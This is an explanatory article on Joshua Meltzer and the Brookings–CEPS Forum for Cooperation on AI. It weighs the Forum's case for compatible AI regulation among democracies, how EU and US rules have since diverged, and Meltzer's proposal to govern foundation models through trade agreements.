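# Joshua Meltzer and the Forum for Cooperation on AI: the case for compatible AI regulation among democracies

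## The Forum, its authors and their argument for compatible rules

The Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI) is a dialogue between government officials and outside experts about how to govern artificial intelligence. Two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, host it. Its authors, among them the trade lawyer Joshua Meltzer, argue that democracies should make their AI rules compatible, though not necessarily identical, so that a company can satisfy several governments without rebuilding or retesting its product for each one.

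### The Forum and its people

Brookings and CEPS set up the Forum in 2019, according to its first report, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021), though Brookings has also given the date as early 2020. The roundtables began in June 2020. The Forum started as a transatlantic discussion among Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, then added Australia, Japan and Singapore. The seven governments represent almost half of world GDP and, by the report's estimate, most of the world's AI research, talent and commerce.

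The University of Melbourne Law School's profile *Dr Joshua Meltzer* describes the Forum as a "track 1.5 dialogue", a diplomatic term for talks that bring together government officials (track 1) and private experts (track 2). Brookings publishes summaries of the meetings, but they are only a few sentences long and name no participants. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which government pressed an idea and which resisted it, and the reports represent only the views of the people who signed them.

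By March 2026 the Forum had held 29 dialogues, and their topics had changed with the policy debate. In October 2022 participants discussed the testing rules in the EU's draft AI law. In 2025 they discussed national "sovereign AI" strategies and the electricity demand of data centres.

Three people led the work behind the 2021 report. Cameron Kerry had been general counsel and acting secretary of the US Department of Commerce, where he ran the Obama administration's work on consumer privacy. Andrea Renda heads research on regulation and the digital economy at CEPS. Meltzer came to AI from trade. He studied law and commerce at Monash University and earned a doctorate in law at the University of Michigan. Before joining Brookings, he was a trade negotiator in Australia's foreign ministry and a diplomat at the Australian embassy in Washington.

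Meltzer had previously written an expert report for Facebook in an Irish court case over the company's transfers of personal data to the United States. He estimated that restricting such transfers could cost the EU economy between €118 billion and €190 billion, and considered those figures low, according to the Irish Times article *Facebook says disclosures to US agencies have ‘appropriate safeguards’*.

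Meltzer had left Brookings by February 2026. That month, in *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) thanked him for his contributions "during his time at Brookings" and named him as a founder of the Forum. Brookings now lists Kerry, Renda and Elham Tabassi as the Forum's leaders. Tabassi arrived in 2025 from NIST, the US government's standards institute, where she had been chief AI adviser. The 2026 report also introduced the phrase "managed interdependence" for reducing risky dependence on foreign AI through chosen partnerships instead of self-sufficiency.

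### What "compatible" means

Harmonisation would mean that Canada, Japan and the EU all passed the same law. Under compatible regulation, also known in the literature as interoperability, their laws would differ, but a Toronto company that makes software for ranking job applicants could sell one product in all three markets and reuse most of its tests and paperwork.

Several tools serve this purpose. An international standard is a voluntary technical specification that experts agree on in a body such as ISO/IEC, for example on how to manage the risks of an AI system. National laws may then refer to it. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets a standard or a legal requirement. Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country accepts tests or audits done in another country against the first country's rules. The Toronto company could then have its software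 checked at home for sale in Japan.

Most of the seven governments also favour a risk-based approach, in which legal requirements increase with the possible harm. A hiring tool would face many requirements and a spam filter almost none. This approach works best when a system has one known use. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks. The EU's law treats these models separately, as "general-purpose AI models".

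These terms are used more loosely than the definitions suggest. Brookings's *Why international cooperation matters in the development of artificial intelligence strategies* introduced the Forum as an exploration of "future harmonization mechanisms", although the report it was presenting disclaims complete harmonisation. Kerry and colleagues borrow a scale of cooperation from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. At the light end, governments exchange information. Further along, they adopt common standards or recognise each other's tests, and at the far end a supranational body writes one rule for all. Kerry and colleagues place the Forum at the light end.

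### The argument of 2021

The argument begins with the cost of incompatible rules to developers. When two governments classify the same AI system differently, or set different requirements for the data behind it, the developer does some of the work twice. Kerry and colleagues expect small firms to suffer most, because large ones can afford the extra engineers and lawyers. They cite the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, after which Google and Facebook's advertising revenue seems to have held up better than that of smaller ad companies.

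Divergent rules also shrink the market, and companies that build one specialised component and license it to others need a large one. The authors imagine a product that combines a language model from Canada, video analysis from Japan and network analysis from France. If each component had to meet different rules in each country of sale, fewer such products would exist, and the large companies that build everything themselves would face less competition.

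Research also benefits from scale, because data, computing power and skilled people are more productive when countries pool them, while governments that work alone duplicate spending on the same facilities. Much of this pooling already happens. International teams wrote 27.8 percent of AI papers in 2019, by one count that the authors cite.

The remaining reasons are political. Democracies largely agree on principles such as fairness, transparency and respect for human rights, and the authors think that turning these into shared practice would build public trust in AI. It would also discourage a race to the bottom, in which governments compete for investment by offering the laxest rules, and set an example against authoritarian uses of AI, above all China's surveillance of its own population and its export of surveillance tools.

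In 2021 no country had a settled body of AI law, and Kerry and colleagues judged alignment "easier to achieve now than later", when each government would have enacted its own scheme and have reasons to defend it. They concluded that the seven governments should consult one another before adopting domestic AI rules and work towards common definitions, approaches to risk and methods of audit. They set out the details in fifteen recommendations.

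The authors caution that cooperation "should not be interpreted as complete global harmonization", since countries legitimately differ in legal tradition, economic structure and national priorities. They want governments to agree on basic principles and then compete to find the best solutions, an approach they call "co-opetition", a term borrowed from business.

### How much the economic reasons prove

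The economic and political reasons support slightly different policies. Compatible rules would save a Canadian developer the cost of duplicate testing in any country where it has customers, democratic or not, so the economic reasons on their own favour including as many countries as possible. The political reasons explain why the group should consist of democracies, but they mainly concern what AI may be used for. Two governments could both outlaw social scoring of citizens and still demand incompatible technical files from every developer. The Forum's conclusion that democracies in particular should make their detailed rules compatible therefore depends on both kinds of reasons.

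The point about research supports the case for compatible rules least. Scientists were already writing more than a quarter of AI papers with colleagues in other countries before any of these governments had a general AI law. Such work needs visas and access to data and computing power. Data protection law affects it, as the authors note, but rules for selling AI products matter much less.

That leaves cost as the main economic reason, but the evidence for it is thin. Where Kerry and colleagues set out their reasons, they give no estimate of the cost of divergent AI rules. Instead they cite a figure from finance of $780 billion a year, or 5 to 10 percent of financial institutions' annual turnover. They credit it to the OECD, but it comes from a survey by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and Business at OECD, a separate body that represents employers to the OECD, as IFAC's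 *Patchwork Financial Regulation a $780 Billion Drag on the Economy* (2018) and their own endnote show.

The two bodies questioned more than 250 regulatory and compliance leaders at large financial institutions and inferred the total from their answers. These leaders know the costs at first hand, but their employers would gain from simpler rules. Finance in 2018 was also working through a decade of reforms that followed the financial crisis, while in 2021 there were hardly any AI-specific rules that could diverge. The survey is more useful for showing how the costs vary with the size of the firm. Institutions with a turnover below $100 million were twice as likely as larger ones to report very material costs, which fits what the authors say about small AI firms.

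In the report's opening lines, Kerry and colleagues cite a 2018 McKinsey Global Institute estimate that AI could add $13 trillion, or about 16 percent, to world output by 2030. They use it to explain why governments were racing to promote AI. The estimate covers AI's total effect and doesn't measure what countries would gain by aligning their rules.

The cost of divergence also depends on what the rules require. In the summary of the 2021 report, varying rules "may necessitate" different versions of a model; in the body, they "will require" developers to build a different model for each market. The cautious wording is better. If one country requires a risk assessment on file and another requires a notice to users, the same model can serve both, and the only extra expense is paperwork. Often a developer can build to the strictest rule and sell everywhere. It needs separate versions only where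 the rules conflict, as they would if one government required tests for ethnic bias and another banned collecting the data to run them. Divergence probably does raise costs and burden small firms more, but the report does not settle whether the cost is large enough to justify years of diplomacy.

### The case for letting countries differ

Differing rules might be worth keeping despite large drawbacks if the variety also has benefits. In 2021 nobody knew which AI rules would work. The EU was proposing one law for all sectors, the United States was proceeding sector by sector, and Singapore relied on voluntary guidance. Governments that try different approaches can learn from each other's results. If one makes a mistake, the damage is mostly limited to its own market and the others can avoid repeating it. If all seven adopt the same rule early, any flaws affect all seven markets, and correcting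 them takes seven decisions.

Later events showed that the danger was real. The draft EU law, which the authors saw as a model for international discussion of risk classes, sorted AI systems into four tiers by use. Thirteen months after the report came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use for a wide range of tasks. The Forum took up general-purpose AI in a dialogue in December 2022. If the seven governments had agreed on the four tiers in 2021, they would have had to reopen the agreement almost at once.

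Kerry and colleagues grant part of this, remarking that keeping some national features "can also be beneficial" because countries learn from one another. They add that the gains from cooperation depend on finding its optimal level, though they do not say how to find it. Their practical answer is to choose what to align. They favour a broad definition of AI that is not tied to any one technique, and they would delay technical standards until a technology has matured. They also propose a shared record of regulatory sandboxes, trials in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, so that countries can learn from each other's experiments.

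This is a good answer for definitions and methods. Governments that define AI or measure harm differently cannot easily compare results, so some alignment helps them learn from each other's approaches. The answer is weaker on the substance of the rules, because once countries agree on which uses count as high-risk, there are fewer experiments left to learn from. The premise about timing has the same weakness. Governments could have aligned easily in 2021 because they had barely started regulating AI, but for the same reason they knew little about what to align on.

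### Who pays for the work

Companies that sell AI in several countries have an obvious interest in a programme that would lower the cost of doing so, and some of the largest of them fund both institutes. The 2021 report lists Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce among the donors to Brookings, alongside public bodies such as the US State Department and the World Bank. Facebook, Google and Microsoft were also donor members of CEPS, and Meltzer had written his report in the Irish case for Facebook. In 2026 Tanner and colleagues named Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC as donors to Brookings, and Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft as donors to CEPS.

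The main worry is that money influences which problems researchers choose and whose costs they count. There is no evidence here that a donor dictated a finding. CEPS advertises corporate membership at €15,000 plus VAT, and its membership page lists input on research priorities through an annual survey as a benefit.

Large companies' interests are mixed, however. If Kerry and colleagues are right about the GDPR, big firms cope with difficult rules better than their small rivals do, so a patchwork of national laws may protect them from competition. The authors also call for audits and for bans on some uses of AI, neither of which obviously benefits the companies on the donor list.

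Both institutes state, in 2021 and again in 2026, that their findings "are not influenced by any donation". The two reports name the donors but not the sums they gave, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much either institute depends on them. The problem extends beyond CEPS. In *Think tanks in Brussels* (2026), a French government planning office, the Office of the High Commissioner for Strategy and Planning, found that information on the funding of the city's think tanks remains patchy because they report their income inconsistently.

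## The 2021 recommendations and what the EU and the United States did

Kerry and colleagues made fifteen recommendations to the seven governments. They thought governments could start on eight of the recommendations in the short term, and gave no time frame for the other seven.

| No. | What governments should do | Time frame |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Consult one another before adopting AI policies | Short; joint declaration later |
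| R2 | Refine a common approach to responsible AI | Short |
| R3 | Agree on a broad, technology-neutral definition of AI | Short |
| R4 | Agree on the outline of a risk-based approach | Short; risk classes later |
| R5 | Agree on uses of AI to prohibit | None given |
| R6 | Cooperate by sector, starting with well-regulated ones | Short |
| R7 | Share a repository of regulatory trials | Short |
| R8 | Exchange experience of AI in government | Short; full collection later |
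| R9 | Cooperate on accountability, including audits | None given |
| R10 | Assess how data rules and AI affect each other | None given |
| R11 | Develop international standards step by step | None given |
| R12 | Encourage Chinese participation in industry-led standards work | None given |
| R13 | Extend trade rules on standards to services | None given |
| R14 | Fund wider participation in standards bodies | None given |
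| R15 | Set criteria and governance for large joint research projects | Short |

### What the Forum asked of regulators

Under R1, each government would commit to consulting the others before adopting AI rules. Canada already had a similar commitment in its guidance on regulatory impact analysis. The authors hoped the other governments would make their own declarations, and eventually a joint one.

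A common definition of AI (R3) matters because the definition determines which products a law covers. Suppose Canada's definition included hand-written decision rules and Japan's included only machine learning. Hiring software that uses hand-written rules could then count as AI in Canada but not in Japan, and agreement on risk or audits would help its maker little. Kerry and colleagues wanted governments to agree on a definition before they wrote different ones into law.

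A shared approach to risk (R4) requires governments to decide which risks to consider, whether to sort AI systems into classes, and what kind of assessment each class needs. The authors expected early agreement on the general idea and slower progress on the classes. A list of prohibitions (R5) would cover uses that no safeguard could make acceptable. The authors suggested starting with generalised social scoring by governments, in which the state rates people on their behaviour across many parts of life and treats them accordingly. Other uses could be added as agreement grew.

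The work by sector (R6) would cover health care, transport and finance, where regulators already have detailed rules. A bank supervisor in London could exchange findings on credit models with one in Singapore before either country had a general AI law. The shared repository (R7) would record what each government learned from its regulatory sandboxes. If governments later designed their sandbox trials alike, a developer might need to go through only one.

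The recommendation on accountability (R9) is brief, but Kerry and colleagues are clearer about auditing in their summary. They wanted a common "or at least a compatible" framework that would let both auditors and developers work across borders.

Most of these steps depend on earlier ones. Governments can hardly agree on prohibitions without a shared view of risk, or recognise each other's audits if the audits test for different things. The repository and the joint research projects (R15) could go ahead without the other steps. The authors hoped that a large project on climate change or disease, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would also make officials settle their differences over data and risk by working on a concrete case. The Forum's October 2022 paper, *AI cooperation on the ground*, returned to the idea of joint research.

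### A common definition

R3 has the best record. The European Commission's draft law of April 2021 defined AI by a list of programming techniques. The final AI Act dropped the list, and its Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The OECD used the same phrase when it revised its own definition in November 2023. The main difference is that the EU includes autonomy and the ability to adapt after release in the definition itself, while the OECD covers them in a separate sentence. American law has used wording close to the OECD's earlier definition since January 2021.

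The OECD deserves most of the credit, because the Forum backed a process that others were leading. OECD experts were already working on the definition in 2021, and Kerry and colleagues described convergence as "already partly underway".

### Prohibited uses

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The Commission first proposed bans in only four areas, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). In 2026 the EU added the ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

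The list grew step by step, much as the Forum had suggested, but only in the EU. The ban on social scoring also goes further than the Forum's starting point, because it covers companies as well as governments. Ordinary credit scoring and fraud detection remain lawful, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A year after the first bans took effect in February 2025, the series reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

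The United States has no general federal list of prohibited AI uses, but in 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That law punishes the person who publishes the image, whereas the EU ban also applies to the company that supplies the tool. The two governments acted against the same harm without agreeing on a prohibition in the Forum's sense.

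The Forum also cannot take credit for the European list, because the Commission had proposed its ban on social scoring six months before the 2021 report came out. The report cited that proposal in its recommendation.

### Risk classes and sectors

The final AI Act kept the draft's four levels of risk. The highest level covers banned practices. The second covers high-risk systems, which include safety components in products such as surgical robots, as well as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The third includes chatbots, whose providers mainly have to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Most other software falls in the fourth level and is subject to no new duties.

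In April 2023, Alex Engler, a co-author of the 2021 report, compared the draft law with American practice in Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*. He found almost complete agreement on principles. The draft Act, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework all included safety, accuracy, non-discrimination and transparency among their principles. But the two American documents were voluntary. NIST had published its framework in January 2023 as guidance for organisations on managing risk from a system's design through to its use.

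In the details, Engler found "far more areas of divergence than convergence". Under the EU draft, a company selling hiring software would have to meet standards for data quality and human oversight, document its system and register it in a public database. In the United States, the company's regulator, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, could enforce discrimination law and require some transparency and an alternative for disabled applicants, but it had no new powers over AI. Most American agencies had not worked out what they could do. A 2019 executive order required agencies to plan how they would regulate AI, but only five of 41 major agencies had done so by December 2022, according to a Stanford count that Engler considered generous.

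Engler had been more hopeful in February 2022. In Brookings' *The EU and U.S. are starting to align on AI regulation*, he cited new appointments and regulatory changes under President Biden as signs that the United States was moving closer to the EU. The later paper suggests that those changes had not given American agencies the legal powers they needed to follow through.

The EU then postponed its high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the duties for hiring, credit and similar uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

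The official reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

That is a little harsh on the changes for particular sectors. The EU moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and into its machinery law. The Commission can also limit duties under the Act where another product law already gives equal protection. Engler had recommended more flexibility between sectors in 2023, partly because it would make cooperation with the United States easier, but the EU's stated aim was to spare companies duplicate work at home. The changes may still help R6, since a European machinery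 regulator can now discuss AI with a foreign counterpart within rules that both know well.

### Foundation models

The two governments have changed their rules most on foundation models, about which the 2021 recommendations said nothing specific. The EU added a chapter on "general-purpose AI models" while legislators were considering the Act. Every provider must document its model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them.

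In April 2023 Engler saw no strong evidence that the United States would do anything similar. Six months later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, he directed agencies to remove rules that hindered AI and called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework.

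The government later returned to testing in a different form. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) nevertheless describes a licensing system in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

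Both governments therefore want the most capable models tested, and they agree more on this than on hiring software. A developer still cannot count on one set of tests satisfying both. The European duties are in published law, while the American arrangement depends on an executive order that the next president could revoke, as Trump revoked Biden's.

### The Trade and Technology Council

The main channel for consultation was the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum of senior officials that first met in September 2021. In a December 2022 roadmap, the two sides agreed to develop common terms and measurement methods, coordinate their work in standards bodies and track new risks together. In May 2023 they published a list of 65 shared AI terms. They also announced joint research on climate forecasting, emergency response, medicine, electricity grids and agriculture. This was similar to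 what R15 proposed, though divided into smaller projects.

This was the kind of cooperation proposed in R1, but the list was a glossary with no legal force. A developer could use it to understand what European and American officials each meant by "bias", but would still have to follow two sets of rules. Ministers met for the sixth time in April 2024, and the Council became inactive after the US administration changed in January 2025.

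The Council made its first commitments on AI a month before the Forum published its report, so the report cannot have prompted them. The Forum's roundtables had begun more than a year earlier and are a more plausible influence, but their published summaries are too brief for outsiders to check this.

Governments have made less progress on shared trials. Each EU member state should have a sandbox running by August 2027, and the Omnibus allows for another at EU level. Trump's Action Plan also recommended sandboxes. But the repository that would connect the seven governments' trials does not seem to exist. In 2023, Engler was still urging the EU and the United States to share what they learned from sandboxes, two years after the Forum had called the idea feasible in the short term.

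Compatible auditing has stalled because most of the EU's standards are unfinished and the United States has no general federal requirement to audit AI. Companies that follow the EU's official standards are legally presumed to comply with the Act, so those standards would be the natural basis for audits. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. An American auditor who wanted to certify hiring software for sale in Europe would therefore lack most of the European tests and have no American ones to match them to.

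### Could Washington lead without rules at home?

Meltzer thought weak regulation at home would reduce American influence abroad. He made this argument in *The US government should regulate AI if it wants to lead*, which Brookings published in May 2023, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified to the Senate. Governments were discussing AI in the Trade and Technology Council, the OECD, the G7 and the Forum itself, where a country with a comprehensive law could present it as a model. The United States had the NIST framework, the Blueprint and existing consumer protection law, but nothing that brought them together, so it was "often left responding to other countries' approaches", above all the EU's.

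Meltzer did not say what the American law should contain, and the witnesses at the hearing had disagreed about it. Altman favoured licensing and auditing powerful models. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, which was closer to the European approach. Meltzer also acknowledged that AI was advancing faster than governments could react, and he asked, but did not answer, whether they could regulate it effectively at all.

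He also underrates what a country can do without a statute. NIST had no power to bind anyone, but its work with the OECD on a catalogue of AI tools and metrics gave the Trade and Technology Council a basis for its own work. But such influence depends on an administration that wants to cooperate, and a law would have been harder to abandon than a roadmap.

The second Trump administration rejected the aim itself. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and said that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. The Action Plan also criticized international bodies, including the OECD and the G7, saying that too many of their efforts promoted burdensome regulation.

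Vance cited the GDPR's cost to small firms, as Kerry and colleagues had, but he concluded that governments should have fewer rules, whereas they had called for compatible ones. His position has some force, because if the United States copied a costly European requirement, American companies would have to meet it for their customers at home as well as for those in Europe. But even if the United States didn't copy it, companies selling in Europe would still have to meet it there unless the EU changed its law.

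American pressure may have contributed to the Omnibus, although the EU would be unlikely to admit it in an official text. The Omnibus gives American companies more time, and Raposo notes that its supporters spoke of protecting Europe's competitiveness. But the late standards were a real problem, and despite the resistance, the EU kept its duties for general-purpose models, which affect the largest American developers most directly. It also added a prohibition.

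Engler's forecast has held up best of those made in 2023. The EU and the United States have moved apart on hiring, credit and similar decisions, and the gap will widen if the European duties begin as planned in December 2027. Meltzer was right that Washington would be left responding to the EU's law, and by December 2026 Congress still had not passed a comprehensive law of its own. But he assumed that an American government would want to lead on AI governance, and the current one has opposed it for most of the time since January 2025.

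The 2021 warning that alignment would become harder with time also has some support. Governments converged on the definition while the EU was still drafting its law, but have made little progress on audits since. Engler more optimistically predicted that American manufacturers of cars, medical devices and other physical products would adopt the EU's AI rules, as many already do with its safety rules. This remains untested because most of the AI rules for these products do not apply until August 2028.

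## Meltzer's proposal to govern foundation models through trade agreements

While the Trade and Technology Council was still active, Meltzer (2023), in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, proposed using trade agreements to govern foundation models. The Council later became inactive without either side breaking a promise that the other could enforce. Trade agreements bind governments more firmly because they are treaties, and many of them let one government bring a complaint against another.

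### From discussion to commitment

The proposal has two levels. At the first, governments try out ideas in forums such as the G7, the Council and the OECD, while experts write technical specifications in standards bodies. At the second, trade negotiators write the results into agreements as commitments. Meltzer thinks having many forums is "potentially a feature rather than a bug", because different groups of countries can adapt quickly. But progress in one forum often fails to reach the others, and he wants trade agreements to spread it.

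In July 2023, large American technology companies promised the White House that they would publish their safety procedures and share information about emerging risks. That October, the G7 released a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI based on those promises. In a 2024 essay for the Hinrich Foundation, Meltzer cited the code as an example of bottom-up international governance.

Meltzer also had existing agreements to build on. In their free trade agreement, New Zealand and the United Kingdom commit to a risk-based approach to AI that takes account of international principles. Australia and Singapore have a digital economy agreement, which is a trade agreement limited to digital matters. Under it, they share research on AI governance and take part in international standards work. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020 and undertook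 to "endeavour" to promote ethical AI frameworks. A promise to endeavour would be hard to enforce in a dispute, and Meltzer would add firmer duties.

### Standards and risk assessments

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade (the TBT Agreement) requires members to base product rules on international standards and to justify any departure, but it applies only to goods. A surgical robot is a good, but a hospital that sends scans to a model on a developer's servers is buying a service. Meltzer would extend the requirement to services in new trade agreements, as the Forum had recommended in 2021 (R13).

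If a government followed an international standard, its AI rules would be presumed to comply with the trade agreement. It could adapt the standard to local needs, but would have to develop its version openly and explain the changes, so that its partners could tell a real need from protectionism. Meltzer would count a standard as international if it met the WTO's existing criteria, which require the body that sets it to work by consensus and be open to all WTO members.

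Meltzer admits that a duty to use international standards may not work well for the EU. ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on AI risk management, helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the AI Act is meant to protect people's fundamental rights. A bank could follow the standard, keep its losses low and still unfairly refuse loans to members of a minority. Meltzer accepts that the European standards bodies may find such standards unsuitable and write their own. The TBT Agreement allows this, so the duty would constrain governments least when they have very different aims.

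The European bodies wrote their October 2026 standard on quality management, EN 18286, specifically for the AI Act (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the European programme's delays partly to the size of the committee and to requirements in the Act that existing international work does not cover.

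Meltzer's other model is the WTO's agreement on food, animal and plant safety (the SPS Agreement). It requires governments to base their safety rules on a risk assessment but lets each decide how much risk to accept. For AI, a government would specify the harms it wanted to prevent, assess the risk and then choose its level of protection. If its rules restricted trade more than that level required, it would have to explain why.

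Governments have less freedom under the SPS Agreement than this might suggest. The EU was entitled to aim for no risk at all, but in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle because the EU had not based the ban on a risk assessment. The harm done when an employer uses software to read workers' emotions is much harder to measure than hormone residues in meat, so a strict duty of this kind could put bans based on rights at a disadvantage. Meltzer's proposed duty to explain is milder, but he does not say how good the explanation would have to be.

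### What mutual recognition saves

Meltzer also wants mutual recognition agreements for AI product tests and audits, with governments agreeing on who may audit and what an audit report must contain.

Suppose an AI tool that helps doctors read scans is sold in three countries and, using invented figures, a full test costs $100,000. Testing it separately in each country costs $300,000. If the second and third countries accept the first test and the maker spends $10,000 on paperwork for each, the total falls to $120,000.

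One test is enough only if the three countries have the same requirements. Suppose $40,000 of the testing for each further country covered requirements specific to that country, such as accuracy among local patients. The laboratory in the maker's home country could do that work, but the maker would still have to pay for it.

| Situation (invented figures) | First country | Each further country | Total |
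|---|---|---|---|
| No recognition | $100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Recognition, same requirements | $100,000 | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| Recognition, some requirements differ | $100,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Recognition, all requirements differ | $100,000 | $110,000 | $320,000 |

If all the requirements differ, the maker would do better to test abroad than to use the recognition agreement. Recognition also does not reduce the cost of building separate versions where the rules conflict, which the totals leave out. Recognition therefore saves the most when countries already share standards, and Meltzer proposes basing assessments and audits on international standards.

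Meltzer expected more outside testing in Europe than the final law requires. Writing before the AI Act was adopted, he said that independent "notified bodies" would assess high-risk systems. Under Article 43 of the final Act, the providers of many such systems, including hiring software, do the assessment themselves. Outside bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems and products such as medical devices, which often need outside assessment under other EU laws anyway.

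Hiring software usually needs no outside test, so the EU has none to recognise. A Canadian provider completes the same self-assessment as a German one. The Act also does not require a conformity assessment of foundation models, although their developers have other duties. Recognition would mostly help companies that put AI into regulated products, a narrower benefit than the paper's focus on foundation models suggests.

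### Turning guidance into obligations

Trade agreements could also cite existing documents. Meltzer suggests the NIST risk framework as an agreed tool for assessing AI risk, partly because it refers to international standards. This would save negotiators from writing their own framework, but NIST can revise its framework at any time, and in 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove several topics from it. Other countries would then have to accept the American changes or keep using a version that NIST had abandoned.

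The G7 code would be harder to convert into binding rules. Meltzer would use trade agreements to make its voluntary commitments binding, including those on disclosing risk management policies. But trade agreements bind governments, so each country would usually need a domestic law to impose the code on developers. Meltzer recognises that governments would also have to agree on what developers should report and in what form. Doing so would mean writing much of a regulation. His suggestion of putting the code into public contracts could take effect sooner, since governments can set conditions for their suppliers, but it would only reach companies that want government business.

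### Source code and audits

Critics object most strongly to a clause that was already common when Meltzer wrote. It bars governments from demanding a program's source code, the instructions programmers write, as a condition of letting a company sell the program. Exporting countries wanted the clause because they accused others, including China, of forcing foreign companies to hand over their technology. Meltzer, whose programme at Brookings received money from IBM and Google's charitable arm, lists the clause among commitments that already increase access to AI and support its governance.

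In *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022), the legal scholar Kristina Irion argues that the clause could prevent governments from requiring audits. Its exceptions generally let a court or regulator demand code in a particular case, often after something has gone wrong, whereas an audit law might require every high-risk system to pass a code review before sale. Irion concludes that laws requiring conformity assessments or certification would conflict with the clause. A government could still invoke the trade agreement's general exceptions for public policy, but it would have to prove that its law met their conditions.

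Irion thinks the clause also covers application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, because they are written in source code. An auditor can use an API to check hiring software for bias by submitting thousands of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If governments could not require access to APIs, they would lose a way to test software while keeping its code secret. The exceptions cover only public bodies, although outsiders can be better at finding problems. American academics, for example, found the code that Volkswagen had used to cheat on diesel emissions tests.

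Meltzer answers that the exceptions leave regulators enough room. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a regulator may demand source code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. Sanchez-Graells, in *Protecting procurement's AI gatekeeping role in domestic law, and trade agreements?*, likewise calls Irion's conclusion debatable, because a "regulatory examination" could cover more than she suggests.

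Whichever legal reading is right, the clause seems to have influenced the AI Act without any formal dispute. According to the Euractiv report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*, Irion obtained internal Commission documents showing that its trade department had asked for changes to the draft. *Digital Trade Rulez*, in the newsletter Most Favoured Nation, reports that the trade officials wanted to narrow the provisions on regulators' access to source code, in line with the EU's trade agreement with the United Kingdom.

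Better drafting could solve much of the problem. *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), a policy brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, recommends dropping the source-code clause or, failing that, defining source code narrowly, excluding APIs and making a practical exemption for conformity assessments. It also recommends letting researchers, workers and consumers take part in audits. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement has no source-code clause, as Irion points out, so governments could adopt most of Meltzer's proposals without one.

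### Who writes the standards

International standards are voluntary, and Meltzer describes the main bodies that write them as industry-led, although governments and civil society also take part. These standards can still settle political questions. For example, a standard for hiring software might set how large a difference in error rates between ethnic groups is acceptable, which many people would expect a parliament to decide. A TBT-style duty would make such a choice matter more, because a trading partner could complain if parliament later chose a stricter limit.

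Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on the EU's AI standards. It had asked the European Commission which organisations the experts involved worked for, and the Commission replied that it held no documents showing this.

The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman that seven of its officials follow the committee's work and that the standards bodies must report every six months on participation by small firms and civil society. It also checks each finished standard before giving it legal effect. But it called standardisation a private, market-driven activity and said it could not interfere with the technical content of a standard that met the legal requirements. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports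 that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness that November.

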